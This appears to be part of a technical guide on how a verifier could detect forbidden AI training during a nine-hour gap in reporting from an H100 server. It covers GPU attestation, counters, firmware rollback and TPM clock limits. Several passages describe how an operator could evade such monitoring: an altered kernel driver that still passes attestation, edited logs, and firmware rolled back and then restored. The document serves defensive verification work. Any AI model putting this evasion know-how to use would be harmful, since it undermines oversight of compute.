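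When the chip powers on, a small processor inside it, the Foundation Security Processor, runs code from read-only memory. This code, the chip's root of trust, checks and starts the security processor's own firmware, which then waits for the host's driver. The driver sends the location, hash and signature of the next piece of code, called the first mutable code. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that code. The first mutable code then checks and loads the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip from then on.

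| Stage | Where the code comes from | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Security processor's permanent code | Permanent memory inside the chip | Nothing, since it runs first |
| Security processor's firmware | Flash memory on the chip's board | The permanent code and, on some boards, a separate security chip |
| First mutable code | The driver's files on the host | The security processor |
| System processor firmware | The driver's files on the host | The first mutable code |

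The last two stages run again when the driver reloads, so the measurements in a report can be newer than the chip's last power-up. None of the documented steps counts the starts or records when they happened.

Secure boot limits which firmware an operator can run during a silence. Unless somebody defeats the chip's security, the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so an operator who wanted to run different firmware would need another genuine NVIDIA release, such as an older one with a known flaw.

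### What the signed report contains

An H100's attestation report holds 64 measurement records and a block of identifying information, according to Gu and colleagues. Each record contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is the firmware in flash memory on the chip's board. The chip signs the report with an attestation key that it derives partly from its firmware measurements.

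Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA. The chip supplies two and the driver supplies the other three, including NVIDIA's root certificate. Because an operator could alter the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It then uses the two version numbers to fetch NVIDIA's reference measurements for the driver and the VBIOS, and compares them with the records.

NVIDIA's reference files for AI chips identify the measurements only by number. If record 20 doesn't match its reference value, the verifier can't tell which component differs. For NVIDIA's network adapters, *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains what individual records hold, such as record 17, which contains the device's identifier. For AI chips, a verifier can still store each full report and compare the 64 records before and after a gap in reporting.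 A changed record would point to a change in firmware or settings, even if both versions were approved.

It is uncertain which processor on the chip produces the report. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, it is the Foundation Security Processor, but according to the company's patents, it is another security processor, SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because the verifier has to trust both processors anyway.

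### What NVIDIA's claims cover

NVIDIA's verification software turns each report into a list of claims, which are results such as "secure boot is enabled". NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents three versions of the list. NVIDIA began offering version 3.0 through its online attestation service in April 2025, and it was still the newest version when NVIDIA updated its *Claims Guide* in April 2026. The claims are the same for Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

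Version 3.0 has 31 claims for each chip. Most of them concern certificates and reference files. The ones below matter most after a silence.

| Claim | What it tells the verifier |
|---|---|
| The nonce matches | The chip made this report in answer to this request |
| Chip identifier and hardware model | The same chip has come back |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Which releases the chip's firmware now comes from |
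| Secure boot and debug status | Whether secure boot is on and debugging is off at present |
| Measurements match | The firmware and settings agree with NVIDIA's reference measurements |
| Switch identifiers (optional) | Which NVSwitch chips, the parts that link AI chips to one another, this chip connects to |

The switch identifiers could help reveal whether someone moved a chip during the silence, because a chip that came back in a different server should list different switches. If the operator returned it to its original place before 07:00, the list would be the same as before.

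None of the three versions includes a reset count, an uptime or a clock reading, so from the published claims alone, a chip that reset ten times overnight would look the same as one that ran without interruption. The 64 hashes cannot easily provide this information, because a hash that included a changing count would no longer match a fixed reference. The raw report may contain fields that NVIDIA's software does not turn into claims, so a verifier designing its own checks should examine those too.

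An uptime figure in an AI chip's signed report would show whether the chip had restarted since 22:00, and roughly when. Adding one would not require new technology. NVIDIA's *mlxuptime Utility* describes a tool that displays how long one of the company's network devices has been running.

Version 3.0 also makes failed checks easier to diagnose than earlier versions did. In version 2.0, one true-or-false claim covered whether the report's certificates were valid, unexpired and unrevoked and whether they matched the chip's firmware. Version 3.0 gives these results separately. When the first report after a silence fails, the verifier can therefore distinguish an expired certificate, which may be an administrative problem, from a firmware mismatch, which needs investigation. Other claims show whether the verifier downloaded the reference files, so a network fault need not be mistaken for a chip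 fault.

### Why the design does not record silences

NVIDIA built the H100's attestation for confidential computing, a mode in which the chip and an encrypted virtual machine on the host protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server. According to Gu and colleagues, the design assumes an adversary who can control the host's operating system, replace the VBIOS, assign the chip to another virtual machine or remove it from the server.

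The design is supposed to keep data secret and unaltered even then, but it does not guarantee that the chip stays available, because whoever controls the host can always cut off service. In a cloud, a customer who loses contact with the chip can stop sending data. Under an international agreement, the operator controls the host, and withholding reports may itself be the violation.

Requests that the host never delivers affect the evidence as well as the duty to report. The chip cannot record requests it never received, so its next report omits them.

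Confidential computing also makes the chip harder to examine. Gu and colleagues tried to read every position in an H100's control registers from the host, more than four million positions. The share returning non-zero values was 7.94% with confidential computing off and 0.02% with it on, when 99.78% returned zero. The chip can also delete its session keys and wipe its memory during a reset, before the host can read that memory. These measures protect customers, but they prevent an investigator from recovering an overnight job from a chip that has since restarted.

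#### A setting that needs a reset

Switching confidential computing on or off takes effect only at the chip's next reset. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each such setting has an active value, which is in effect now, and a persistent value, which the chip applies at later starts. If the mode was on at both 22:00 and 07:00, an operator who worked with it off in between must have reset the chip at least twice, once to turn it off and once to turn it back on.

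An operator might have a practical reason to turn confidential computing off. Gu and colleagues' server had eight H100s, but they tested confidential computing on one because it did not support several chips working together there. Newer drivers support multi-chip modes, as NVIDIA's *Change Log* for its monitoring library shows. On a server without these modes, somebody who wanted to train a model across all eight chips overnight would have to turn confidential computing off.

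The rise in the reset count from 41 to 43 would allow that. The operator could have changed the setting soon after 22:00, so that the chips started without confidential computing at count 42, and changed it back before they started at count 43. The count alone does not show that this happened, but the verifier could rule it out if other evidence established that a chip had reset only once.

The operator can change the setting without using the host's operating system. Gu and colleagues also list the server's management controller as a route for configuring the chip, and a change made that way might leave no entry in the operating system's logs.

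### The modified driver that passed

In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes compiling and loading an altered version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's core. The chip's measurements still matched the references, including those for the "driver", so the report did not reveal the change.

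According to the reply, the driver measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the chip. The chip measures that firmware along with its VBIOS and fuses, but NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver. The driver's version number in a report therefore identifies a release but does not show that the host runs an unaltered copy.

This gap matters less when confidential computing is used as intended, because the driver runs inside the encrypted virtual machine and the main processor can attest to that machine separately. The developer concluded that the host's side of the attestation would have to cover the driver, possibly with Linux's IMA. A verifier who collects only the chips' reports lacks that attestation from the host. IMA's list would help only if the administrator's policy covered kernel drivers and the host had not restarted since.

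An altered driver could distort the evidence about a silence, because most of the chip's unsigned records reach the verifier through the driver. The operator could write one that omits errors or changes totals, and the chip's signed report would still match. This takes some programming skill, and the operator would have to keep the false figures consistent from one reading to the next.

### Totals that survive on the board

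Each NVIDIA data-centre chip has a small store of persistent data on its board, called the InfoROM. It holds settings, a lifetime total of memory errors and a "black box" that includes how long the chip has been in use with a driver. Administrators can read these with the command-line tool nvidia-smi or through NVML, the programming library it uses. NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual and the *Device Queries* chapter of its NVML manual explain when many of the records reset to zero.

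| Record | What happens at a driver reload or reset | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recent memory errors | Starts again from zero when the driver loads | Clear it with nvidia-smi |
| Lifetime memory errors | Survives | On the A100 and later chips, nvidia-smi cannot clear it |
| Driver-loaded time | Survives, probably minus any time not yet saved | nvidia-smi lists no option to clear it |
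| Energy used | Starts again from zero when the driver reloads | Reload the driver |
| The driver's event and error records, read through nvidia-smi | Cover only the period since the driver loaded | Reload the driver |
| Error messages in the Linux system log | Usually survive on disk | Edit or delete them |

#### Driver-loaded time

The driver-loaded time may be the most useful of these totals. It is the total number of seconds the chip has had a driver loaded, and programs can request it through NVML version 595 or later. Ordinary software can't use the chip without a driver, so the increase during a gap in reporting is an upper limit on how long the chip could have worked in that gap.

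Suppose one chip's total was 31,500,000 seconds at 22:00 and 31,506,600 at 07:00. The driver was then loaded for 6,600 seconds, or one hour and 50 minutes. If all eight chips had similar readings, they could have done fewer than 15 chip-hours of work, instead of the 72 possible during the nine-hour silence. The loaded time is also plausible given that the TPM's clock advanced two hours, since the driver loads some time after the host starts.

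The total also moves with the chip, because it is stored in the InfoROM on the chip's board. If the total rose by seven hours while the old server's TPM clock advanced by two, the chip might have worked the other five hours in a different server.

Driver-loaded time can rise without the chip doing any work, because the driver may stay loaded while the chip is idle, especially in "persistence mode", which keeps it loaded when no program is using the chip. The total may also be slightly too low after a power cut, because the driver saves black-box data to the InfoROM only from time to time and anything since the last save is probably lost. Most importantly, the figure is unsigned. It is good evidence when an honest operator is confused about what happened, but much weaker when the operator had the time and skill to alter the driver.

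#### Memory errors and pending repairs

Chips such as the H100 detect errors in their memory, correct most of them, and keep a lifetime total. If the total is higher after a gap in reporting than before it, the chip had power at some point during the gap. The rise does not show that a job was running, because the driver also scans the memory when it starts the chip, and that scan might find errors. An unchanged total shows very little, since a healthy chip may run for hours without an error.

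A verifier might also mistake a miscalculated value for a sign of tampering. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a lifetime error total of 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, which is the largest number that 64 bits can hold and the usual result when software subtracts one from a counter at zero. Dell attributes the total to a miscalculation and advises customers to update the driver.

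Faulty memory can also provide evidence that a chip did not reset. The chip can replace a faulty memory row with a spare, but the replacement takes effect only after a reset. The nvidia-smi tool shows whether a replacement is pending. Suppose one was pending at both 22:00 and 07:00. A power cut in between should have completed it, so the operator's claim of a power cut would be in doubt unless another fault had appeared after the chip restarted. If the replacement was complete by 07:00, the chip had reset at least once.

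#### Energy and activity

The energy total can also show that a chip or its driver restarted, because a restart resets it to zero. An H100 that averaged 500 watts over 30 days would use about 1,300 megajoules. If its total was 1,300 megajoules at 22:00 and 0.5 megajoules at 07:00, the driver must have reloaded in between. If the total was 1,301 megajoules at 07:00, the driver had probably run continuously, which would contradict a claim that the power was cut. The operator could not restore the old total by running the chip hard until morning, since nine hours at 700 watts use only about 23 megajoules.

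The new total helps test the operator's account of the period since the last restart. In two hours, a chip uses 0.5 megajoules at an idle draw of 70 watts and 5 megajoules at 700 watts. In the forum thread *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a user reports that an idle chip's total rose by 70 to 100 joules every five seconds, when its power readings implied 160. Even if an H100's counter were wrong by as much, a verifier could still distinguish an idle chip from one at full power.

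In the nine-hour case, the energy total at 07:00 covers at most the period since the host's second restart. The separate total for the start with count 42 is lost.

The utilisation figure that administrators often watch is even less useful as a record of the past, because it gives only the share of time that the chip was busy over the last second or less. It can also be high just after start-up, when the driver is scanning the memory. Accounting mode provides a better record, listing each program that used the chip and how long it ran. However, an administrator has to turn it on beforehand and can clear the list with one command, and newer entries eventually overwrite older ones. A missing list after a silence is therefore not suspicious unless the verifier had required one.

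The driver writes numbered errors, which NVIDIA calls Xid errors, to the Linux system log, and these may explain why a chip stopped answering. A serious error shortly after 22:00 would support a claim that a chip had failed. The same log normally shows when the driver loaded, so it may contain an entry for every start during the night, including the one with count 42. The operator can edit the file, but it contains many other timed messages from the same period, so a careless edit may leave gaps or contradictions. If the host started another operating system from a USB stick, that system would probably have kept its own log, or none.

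These details apply only to NVIDIA's chips. AMD, Google and Huawei use their own firmware and management tools, so a verifier has to establish separately what their chips sign, which totals they save and who can clear them. NVIDIA introduced measured boot and a root of trust inside the chip with the H100's generation. The older A100 has lifetime error totals but no equivalent start-up evidence.

### The management controller's log

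The management controller's log may cover periods when the host and the AI chips were off. On many servers, administrators can read it over the network without starting the host, so reading it doesn't raise the TPM's reset count.

In the nine-hour case, this log is the first place to look for the extra restart. An entry for power returning at 05:00 and another for a host restart at 05:20 would fit the operator's account of a single power cut, plus one restart the operator forgot to mention. Two entries for power returning would suggest that the supply failed twice. If the log contained a command to switch the host off at 22:10 and no power failure, somebody probably shut it down on purpose.

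The controller cannot write log entries without power, so it usually records a complete outage only after power returns. The entry's timestamp may therefore be close to the end of the outage. The verifier has to infer when the outage began from other evidence, such as the last entry before the gap or the logs of equipment that stayed on.

Temperature entries in the event log could also suggest heavy work, since eight busy chips produce a lot of heat. But most controllers log a temperature only when it crosses a warning limit, which a well-cooled server may never reach. Some operators save regular temperature and power readings from the controller on another machine, and those would distinguish an idle server from a busy one far more clearly than the event log does.

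An administrator can clear the log or change the controller's clock. Many controllers write a new entry when somebody clears the log, so a log whose first entry records a clearing at 06:45 would need an explanation. When a log fills up, some controllers stop adding entries and others overwrite the oldest. A verifier who copied the log at 22:00 can check whether the old entries are still there in the morning. If they have disappeared, the operator should be able to show that the log was full or identify who cleared it.

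## How firmware versions reveal rollback

In the nine-hour case, the firmware versions at 07:00 matched those at 22:00, but the operator could have installed an older release after 22:00 and restored the approved one before the reports resumed. Some devices store a number that can rule this out. NVIDIA documents such a number for one of its network adapters, but its AI chips do not appear to report one.

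### Why a valid signature is not enough

When a manufacturer fixes a firmware flaw, it signs and publishes a new release. The old release still has a valid signature, so secure boot alone would let it start. In the documentation for its vehicle chips, NVIDIA gives this as the reason for a separate version check. Attackers can also often learn roughly where the flaw was from the announcement of the fix, which makes the old release a convenient target.

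An operator can train a forbidden model on approved firmware, so the operator gains from rollback mainly when the older release has a flaw that weakens attestation or lacks a restriction that the newer one enforces. A verifier who finds signs of rollback therefore has reason to doubt the chip's other reports.

The usual check on an H100's report does not catch rollback, because the verifier uses the reference measurements for whichever versions the report lists. NVIDIA's public reference service has a separate entry for each release, as an Internet Engineering Task Force wiki page shows. A chip running a genuine old release will therefore match the entry for that release and pass the check.

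The verifier therefore has to set its own oldest acceptable version. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list minimum VBIOS versions for confidential computing, which could serve as a starting point. The minimum differs by model, beginning with 96.00.D9 for the H100 and 96.00.5E for the H800, a variant of the same chip. Each pair of characters is a hexadecimal number, so the H800's minimum is much lower.

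### The check at start-up

Three numbers matter here. The release version identifies a particular release and changes every time. The security version number rises only when a release fixes a security flaw, so several releases can share one. The stored minimum is the lowest security version number that the device will start. Suppose a device has had these four releases:

| Release | What changed | Security version number |
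|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | First release | 5 |
| 2.2 | Fixed a security flaw | 6 |
| 2.3 | Improved performance | 6 |
| 2.4 | Fixed a second security flaw | 7 |

At start-up, the device compares the firmware's security version number with its stored minimum. According to NVIDIA's *Ratchet Constraints*, which covers the company's vehicle chips, the chip abandons the start if the firmware's number is below the minimum and otherwise continues. With a minimum of 6, the device above would refuse release 2.1 and accept the other three. An operator could still go back from 2.4 to 2.3, which would bring back the second flaw.

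On the vehicle chips, a failed check resets the system or stops it from starting. A device that behaves this way might show an extra restart after someone tried to install firmware below the minimum version.

Many devices store the minimum firmware version they will accept in fuses. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, written for its small Jetson computers, explains that software can burn a fuse, changing its bit from 0 to 1, but can never change it back. This makes ordinary binary numbers awkward, because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) would require one fuse to return to 0. A device that raises its minimum after it leaves the factory can instead count burnt fuses, so that five burnt fuses mean a minimum of 5. Each increase then uses up one of a limited number of fuses.

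NVIDIA also describes a second set of fuses on its vehicle chips that holds an ordinary binary number. The company burns these fuses on the production line and software cannot change them, so they cannot show what happened while a chip was silent.

Some devices raise the minimum firmware version automatically when a newer release first starts, while others wait for a command. A manufacturer may prefer to wait so that customers can return to the previous release if the new one causes trouble. Until someone sends the command, the device will still start the older, flawed release.

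### How a games console records its updates

The Nintendo Switch, a games console, shows what burnt fuses can reveal about a device's past. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a page on a wiki run by enthusiasts, lists how many burnt fuses each version of the console's system software expects. These are some of the entries for consoles sold to the public:

| System version | Burnt fuses expected |
|---|---|
| 9.0.0 to 9.0.1 | 11 |
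| 9.1.0 to 9.2.0 | 12 |
| 10.0.0 to 10.2.0 | 13 |
| 11.0.0 to 12.0.1 | 14 |

The console's first boot loader counts the burnt fuses each time it starts. If the count is higher than the number set for its version, it stops immediately. If the count is lower, it burns the missing fuses, forces a reset and checks again.

If an investigator finds 13 burnt fuses, the console must have started a version between 10.0.0 and 10.2.0 at some point, and it has never started version 11.0.0 or later in the ordinary way. The count doesn't show when this happened, or whether the owner installed every earlier version or jumped straight from 1.0.0. It also doesn't show whether the owner later went back from 10.2.0 to 10.0.0, since the expected count is 13 for both.

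In the development consoles that Nintendo supplies to game developers, the fuses record almost nothing about which firmware has run. The expected count stays at one from version 3.0.0 through 18.1.0, so the fuses would not stop a downgrade between those versions. A verifier relying on any device's fuses should check that the device is an ordinary production unit.

A server's firmware might also force a reset after an update. If it restarted the host after raising the stored minimum version, one update could raise the TPM's reset count by two. The operator in the nine-hour case has not mentioned an update, and the unchanged firmware versions make one unlikely.

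### What a network adapter reports

NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 is a network adapter, the part that connects a server to other machines. It is not an AI chip, but NVIDIA publishes a detailed list of what the adapter's signed measurements contain. These entries from version 1.3.0 of the list in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* are relevant to rollback:

| Index | What the adapter reports | In NVIDIA's reference set? |
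|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 | Release versions of its platform firmware and network firmware | Yes |
| 9, 10 | Current security version numbers of the same firmware | Yes |
| 14 | Whether anyone has applied a debug token since the last reset, and whether one is in use | Yes, with every bit at zero |
| 15, 16 | Firmware identifiers, which should match those in the adapter's certificates | Yes |
| 18 | Stored minimums for the network firmware, the security controller's firmware and its boot loader | No |
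| 50 | Details of the debug token, including the device and firmware version | No |

A verifier who only compares the measurements with the reference set will not check the stored minimums. NVIDIA probably leaves them out of the set because the right value depends on each adapter's history and can differ between two adapters on the same release. The verifier has to save index 18 from each report and compare it with the value in the next.

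A reading of the stored minimum firmware version is most useful if it was taken before the chip went silent. If the minimum was 6 at 22:00, no firmware with a lower number could have started during the night unless somebody defeated the check. If the verifier first reads the minimum at 07:00, a value of 6 shows much less, because the operator could have run older firmware all night and raised the minimum at 06:50.

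The meaning of some entries has changed between versions of the list. In version 1.2.0, index 18 was reserved and always read 0xFF (255), so a careless verifier could mistake it for a very high minimum. In version 1.1.0, index 14 was reserved and had every bit set to one, so a routine firmware update could change all of those bits to zero even if no one used a debug token. The verifier should first check index 1, which appears to give the version of the list.

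#### Debug tokens

A debug token is a signed permission that unlocks debugging functions, usually on one particular device. The ConnectX-8 has three kinds, including one for customer support and one for debugging firmware. For each kind, index 14 has one bit that shows whether somebody has applied a token since the last reset and another that shows whether one is in use now.

The reference set expects all of these bits to be zero, so the ordinary comparison will fail if somebody has applied a token since the last reset, even if they have since removed it. An operator with a genuine support case should be able to produce the correspondence with NVIDIA. If the bits are zero after a silence, the verifier can conclude only that nobody has applied a token since the adapter last reset. Someone who used a token during the silence could have cleared the trace by restarting the adapter.

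### The search for a stored minimum on AI chips

NVIDIA's published claims for the H100 do not appear to include a security version number or a stored minimum, but indirect evidence suggests that its chips have something similar. Debian's *ga102.rs*, a file from the Linux driver for NVIDIA chips, contains a function that reads a "fuse version" from a chip of the A100's generation. According to comments in a copy of the driver hosted by Radix Linux, firmware can come with several signatures of different versions, and the driver uses a fuse register to determine which is valid. This suggests that burning a fuse can make the chip reject signatures it used to accept, which would block old firmware.

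That code concerns the generation before the H100, and the H100 starts differently. For the H100 and its successor, the Linux kernel documentation describes a signature check before the driver's firmware starts, but no version check. The chip may still check the version internally.

According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use its confidential computing products with release 1.8.0 or later of the H100 generation's firmware package are not supported in rolling back to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that the chips refuse the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA will not help customers who install it. A verifier could find out by trying the rollback on a spare server. If the chips refuse, a report showing release 1.8.0 at 22:00 would mean that the chip could not have run release 1.7.1 later that night.

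### Keys that change with the firmware

An AI chip's attestation key can also reveal a firmware change. Gu and colleagues explain that the H100 derives this key from a secret held in its fuses and certain firmware measurements. Different firmware should therefore produce a different key with a different certificate.

The toy formula used earlier for PCRs illustrates this. Suppose the chip's secret is 40. Release 2.2 has a measurement of 25, so the chip divides 4025 by 97 and keeps the remainder, 48, as its key. Release 2.1 has a measurement of 61, so 4061 gives a key of 84. When the operator restores release 2.2, the chip derives 48 again. A real chip uses a one-way cryptographic function, so nobody can calculate the secret from the key.

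A verifier who keeps the certificate from every report can compare the first new certificate after a silence with the earlier ones. If it differs from the last one, the measured firmware has changed, although an ordinary update could also be the cause. If it contains a key that the chip last used eight months ago, the chip has probably returned to the firmware it ran then. Gu and colleagues do not specify which measurements go into the key, so some firmware changes may leave it the same.

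#### The TPM's own firmware

A flaw in the TPM's own firmware could undermine the reset count and clock that the verifier relies on. Every statement a TPM signs, including a quote, contains the TPM's firmware version, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025). With most attestation keys, the TPM obscures the version, as it does the reset count, but the verifier can still tell whether the version changed between two quotes signed with the same key.

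The guidance also describes how to get the TPM's true firmware version. The verifier encrypts a one-time key so that only the TPM holding a known endorsement key can use it, and the TPM then signs its version with the one-time key. One suggested use is to check whether a firmware update took effect or somebody interrupted or circumvented it.

Some newer TPMs have a special endorsement key that changes whenever the firmware does. The TPM's boot loader certifies each new key, so the verifier can tell from the certificate which firmware the TPM is running. As with an AI chip, restoring the original firmware should also restore the original key.

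### Four histories of the same device

Suppose a device with the four releases listed earlier reports its security version number and stored minimum, and derives its attestation key from its firmware. At 22:00 it was running release 2.2, and its security version number was 6 and its stored minimum 5. The operator had installed the fix for the first flaw, but nobody had raised the minimum to match. The table shows what the verifier would find at 07:00 after each of four possible nights.

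| What happened overnight | Release | Security version number | Stored minimum | Attestation key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2.2 | 6 | 5 | Same as at 22:00 |
| The operator upgraded to 2.4 | 2.4 | 7 | 5, or higher if somebody raised it | New |
| The operator went back to 2.1 and left it there | 2.1 | 5 | 5 | The key the device had when it last ran 2.1 |
| The operator went back to 2.1, then restored 2.2 | 2.2 | 6 | 5 | Same as at 22:00 |

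The upgrade and the downgrade to 2.1 are easy to recognise in the morning, even without the stored minimum, but the rollback that the operator reversed looks the same as a night when nothing changed. The device accepted release 2.1 because it met the minimum of 5, and running older firmware does not raise the minimum.

If the minimum had been 6 at 22:00, the device would have refused release 2.1, and the rollback and its reversal could not have happened. The stored minimum is evidence because it prevents the device from running older releases. The verifier gets the most from it by requiring operators to raise it soon after each security fix.

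A rollback that is later reversed may leave traces outside the device. According to NVIDIA's update guide for its DGX B200 server, an administrator must switch on a "force update" setting in the management controller to install older firmware. The guide's sample output shows that the controller creates a numbered record for each update, with a start time and the name of the firmware file. The record is unsigned, and resetting the controller to its factory settings, which the guide also explains how to do, would probably delete it.

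Old firmware can also cause faults that appear in the host's system log. For example, NVIDIA's driver release notes, *Version 580.126.16(Linux)*, warn that the driver will not start some H100-generation chips with a VBIOS older than 96.00.68. An operator who rolled one of those chips back to such a VBIOS would also need an older driver, and the log might show both the failed start and the driver change.

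### Innocent downgrades

Forced firmware downgrades are ordinary maintenance, so a lower version number after a gap in reporting does not by itself show bad intent. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still listed a procedure for forced downgrades in July 2026.

Sometimes the manufacturer recommends the downgrade. NVIDIA's *Downgrading Firmware for Mellanox ConnectX-4 Cards* describes a software package that automatically installed firmware 12.28.2040 on network cards in its DGX servers, although the recommended version was 12.28.2006. NVIDIA corrected the package, but the corrected package would not replace newer firmware with older, so owners had to force the downgrade. A verifier could check an owner's explanation for such a downgrade against the manufacturer's notice.

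A replacement part installed during a repair can also come with old firmware. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, customers report H100s with VBIOS 96.00.30, when the confidential computing guide required at least 96.00.68. One customer got the newer version from their hardware supplier. A replacement AI chip has a different device identifier and identity key, so the verifier can distinguish it from the original chip running older firmware.

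On a DGX H100, investigators can also compare a chip's firmware version with those of the other seven. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* states that administrators cannot update one AI chip's firmware separately and must update the whole eight-chip tray. So if seven chips have the current release and one has an older release, a replaced part or a failed update is more likely than a deliberate rollback.

Recovery copies are another possible cause. Many devices keep a second copy of their firmware, which may be older, in case the first is damaged. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, each component with an external root of trust in the network switches of GB200 systems has two flash stores, and the signed measurements cover both. If a 22:00 report already showed the older release in one of the stores, it would give some support to a claim that the component fell back to that release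 after a power cut.

Different TPM firmware versions on neighbouring servers are normal. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists four, from 15.21 to 15.25. An overnight change from 15.25 to 15.21 on one server would be more surprising, and the operator should be able to explain it.

### Could the nine-hour silence hide a rollback?

The matching versions rule out an upgrade or downgrade that was still in place at 07:00, but not a rollback that the operator reversed before then. The operator had enough time to do this. The July 2026 guide gives 11 minutes and 11 seconds for updating the AI chips' tray on a DGX H100. If a downgrade takes about as long, installing the old firmware and restoring the approved version would take about 22 minutes, plus the restarts.

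New tray firmware takes effect only after the server's power goes off and on again, according to the DGX B200 guide. If the same is true of this server, rolling the firmware back and then restoring it would take two host restarts, which would match the observed rise in the reset count from 41 to 43.

The operator could also have rolled back part of the chips' firmware without restarting the host. The driver supplies that part, so loading an older driver would replace it with an older version, unless the chips refuse that version. Reloading the current driver would then restore the current version. Neither step would change the reset count, so this rollback would not explain the rise from 41 to 43, but it could still have happened.

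The server may also contain a ConnectX-8 that reported its stored minimums at 22:00. Those minimums could rule out old firmware on the adapter for the night, but not on the eight AI chips. For the chips, the verifier would have to rely on the management controller's update records and the host's system log, both of which the operator can alter.

The extra restart more likely came from a fault or a technician's reboot than from a rollback that was later reversed. An operator who only wanted to run forbidden work overnight could have done it on the approved firmware, without the two restarts that drew the verifier's attention.

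## What clocks show about time under power

The host's TPM clock advanced two hours during the nine-hour silence, which the verifier timed by recording on its own clock when each quote arrived. A TPM's clock normally stops when the server loses power, so the missing seven hours suggest that the server was off for much of the night. But a power failure can also erase time the clock has already counted, so the server may have run for more than two hours. The verifier can calculate how much more from the rules in the TPM standard.

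### Time, Clock and Safe

The rules below come from the 2019 edition of the Trusted Computing Group's standard. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a newer version from March 2026, but a server's TPM follows whichever edition its maker built it to.

A TPM keeps two time values in milliseconds, called Time and Clock. Time counts how long the TPM's timing circuit has had power. Software cannot set it, and it returns to zero when the circuit loses power. Clock advances at the same rate but continues from one start to the next, because the TPM regularly saves a copy in non-volatile memory. Software can move Clock forward but not back, except by clearing the TPM. In Linaro's copy of the standard's sample code, the TPM rejects any new Clock value below the current one.

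To limit wear on non-volatile memory, the standard lets a TPM wait up to 2^22 milliseconds (about 70 minutes) between saves of Clock. When an operating system shuts down properly, it notifies the TPM, which then saves Clock in full. If power is lost suddenly, the TPM loses the time Clock has counted since the last save.

Suppose Clock stood at 100 hours when the TPM last saved it, and the power failed 40 minutes later. At the next start, Clock resumes from 100 hours and repeats values that the TPM may already have signed. A yes-or-no flag called Safe indicates this risk. In Android's copy of the sample code, the TPM sets Safe to "no" at power-on if the last shutdown was not orderly. The flag returns to "yes" after the next regular save.

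A quote contains Clock and Safe but not Time, so a verifier that needs Time has to request the signed time report that also helps with disguised reset counts. Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime(1)* describes a program that produces one. In its sample output, Time and Clock are both 13,673,142 milliseconds (about three hours and 48 minutes), as they would be if the TPM had kept power since its Clock was last at zero.

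The Time value would show the verifier when the server last started. If it read 100 minutes at 07:00 in the nine-hour case, the second restart happened at about 05:20. The verifier can still work this out from a report taken later in the day, as long as nobody has restarted the server since. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of the rules for TPMs in PCs, requires them to support the command that produces this report, as earlier versions have since 2017.

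### A limit on the powered time

The verifier wants to know P, the longest time the server could have had power between the two quotes. Four other quantities determine it:

- A is the amount Clock advanced between the quotes.
- n is the number of unclean restarts, meaning restarts that lost some of Clock.
- U is the longest interval between saves.
- r is the slowest rate at which Clock could have run, where 1 is the speed of a perfect clock.

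While the server has power, Clock gains at least r × P. Each unclean restart then takes away at most U. The advance that the verifier sees is therefore at least the gain minus the losses:

A ≥ rP − nU

Rearranging this gives the limit:

P ≤ (A + nU) / r

In the nine-hour case, A is 120 minutes and U is 69.9 minutes. The reset count rose by two, so n is 2 if both restarts were unclean. With an accurate clock, P is at most 120 + 139.8 = 259.8 minutes, or about four hours and 20 minutes. The server therefore had no power for at least four hours and 40 minutes of the silence.

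The following night would come close to the limit. It assumes that the TPM saved Clock just before 22:00.

| Period with power | Minutes powered | Lasting gain on Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 to 23:09, then power lost just before the next save | 69 | 0 |
| 02:00 to 03:09, then power lost just before the next save | 69 | 0 |
| 05:00 to 07:00 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 258 | 120 |

The same two quotes could also result from a power cut just after 22:00, with power back at 05:00 and one quick restart, if the TPM saved Clock often enough to lose almost nothing. The server would then have run for only two hours.

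If the verifier knew that one of the restarts was an ordinary reboot, it might set n to 1, which would lower the limit to three hours and 10 minutes. This is risky because, under an exception in the standard, a TPM does not save Clock at an orderly shutdown if Safe was "no" when the warning arrived. If a technician did an orderly reboot 20 minutes after the power returned, those 20 minutes could still disappear. The verifier should therefore treat every restart as unclean unless it has evidence that Safe was "yes" beforehand.

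The limit depends heavily on the save interval, and many TPMs may save more often than the standard requires. With the interval in one of the standard's examples, 2^12 milliseconds (about four seconds), two unclean restarts could lose only about eight seconds, and the limit would be almost exactly two hours. A TPM lists its save interval among its fixed properties, so the verifier can request the value when registering the server and check it on a TPM of the same model.

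### Slow clocks

The calculation so far assumes an accurate clock, but the standard requires only that Clock's normal rate be within 15% of true time. If this TPM ran 15% slow, r would be 0.85 and the limit would rise to five hours and six minutes.

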